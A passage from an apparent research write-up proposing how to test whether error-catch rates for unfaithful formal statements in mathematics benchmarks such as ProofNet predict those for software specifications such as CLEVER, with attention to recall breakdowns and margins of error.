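No published result establishes whether catch rates measured in mathematics predict those for software. The evidence above suggests that the fairest proxy is the catch rate for mathematical statements that are unfaithful but not false. A prover can't refute these statements, just as a verifier can't reject a weak specification that the code meets, so finding the error depends on comparing the statement with its source.

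*Ground False* identified 100 such statements in ProofNet, alongside 104 false ones. A researcher could give both groups to the same blind translator and judge, and report recall separately for each, because a combined figure can mislead. If a check caught 90% of the false statements and 50% of the other group, its overall recall would be 70%, but the 50% would better indicate how it would perform on software specifications.

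The researcher should also separate statements that are stronger than their source. Some auditors count them as unfaithful, but in software a specification that guarantees more than the requirement does no harm if the code meets it. Omissions matter most, and they are also the errors that a translator or judge can most easily fill in without noticing. The test should include the repaired versions from ProofNet-Verified to measure false alarms.

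If recall on the weaker statements were close to recall on the false ones, that would suggest that how easily an error shows up in English doesn't depend much on whether a prover could have found it. The existing figures for mathematics would then be a reasonable first estimate for short, self-contained specifications, though probably still too optimistic for a large project with its own definitions and vague requirements. If recall on the weaker statements were much lower, much of the success in the published figures would come from catching errors that other software can find anyway. That would be a reason to expect worse results on software, but not conclusive evidence, since claimcheck caught a larger share of planted errors in Dafny contracts than in Lean theorems.

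The sample would be large enough for a rough answer. With 100 statements and 80% recall, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

CLEVER could be used to test how well mathematics stands in for software. Claude produced verified programs for 34 of CLEVER's flawed tasks. These are natural examples of what worries software developers, and the benchmark's team is preparing corrected versions. If the same translator and judge caught about the same share of errors in these tasks as among ProofNet's weaker statements, mathematics would be a fair guide. With only 34 tasks, the margin of error at 80% recall would be about 13 percentage points, so the comparison could reveal only a large difference.
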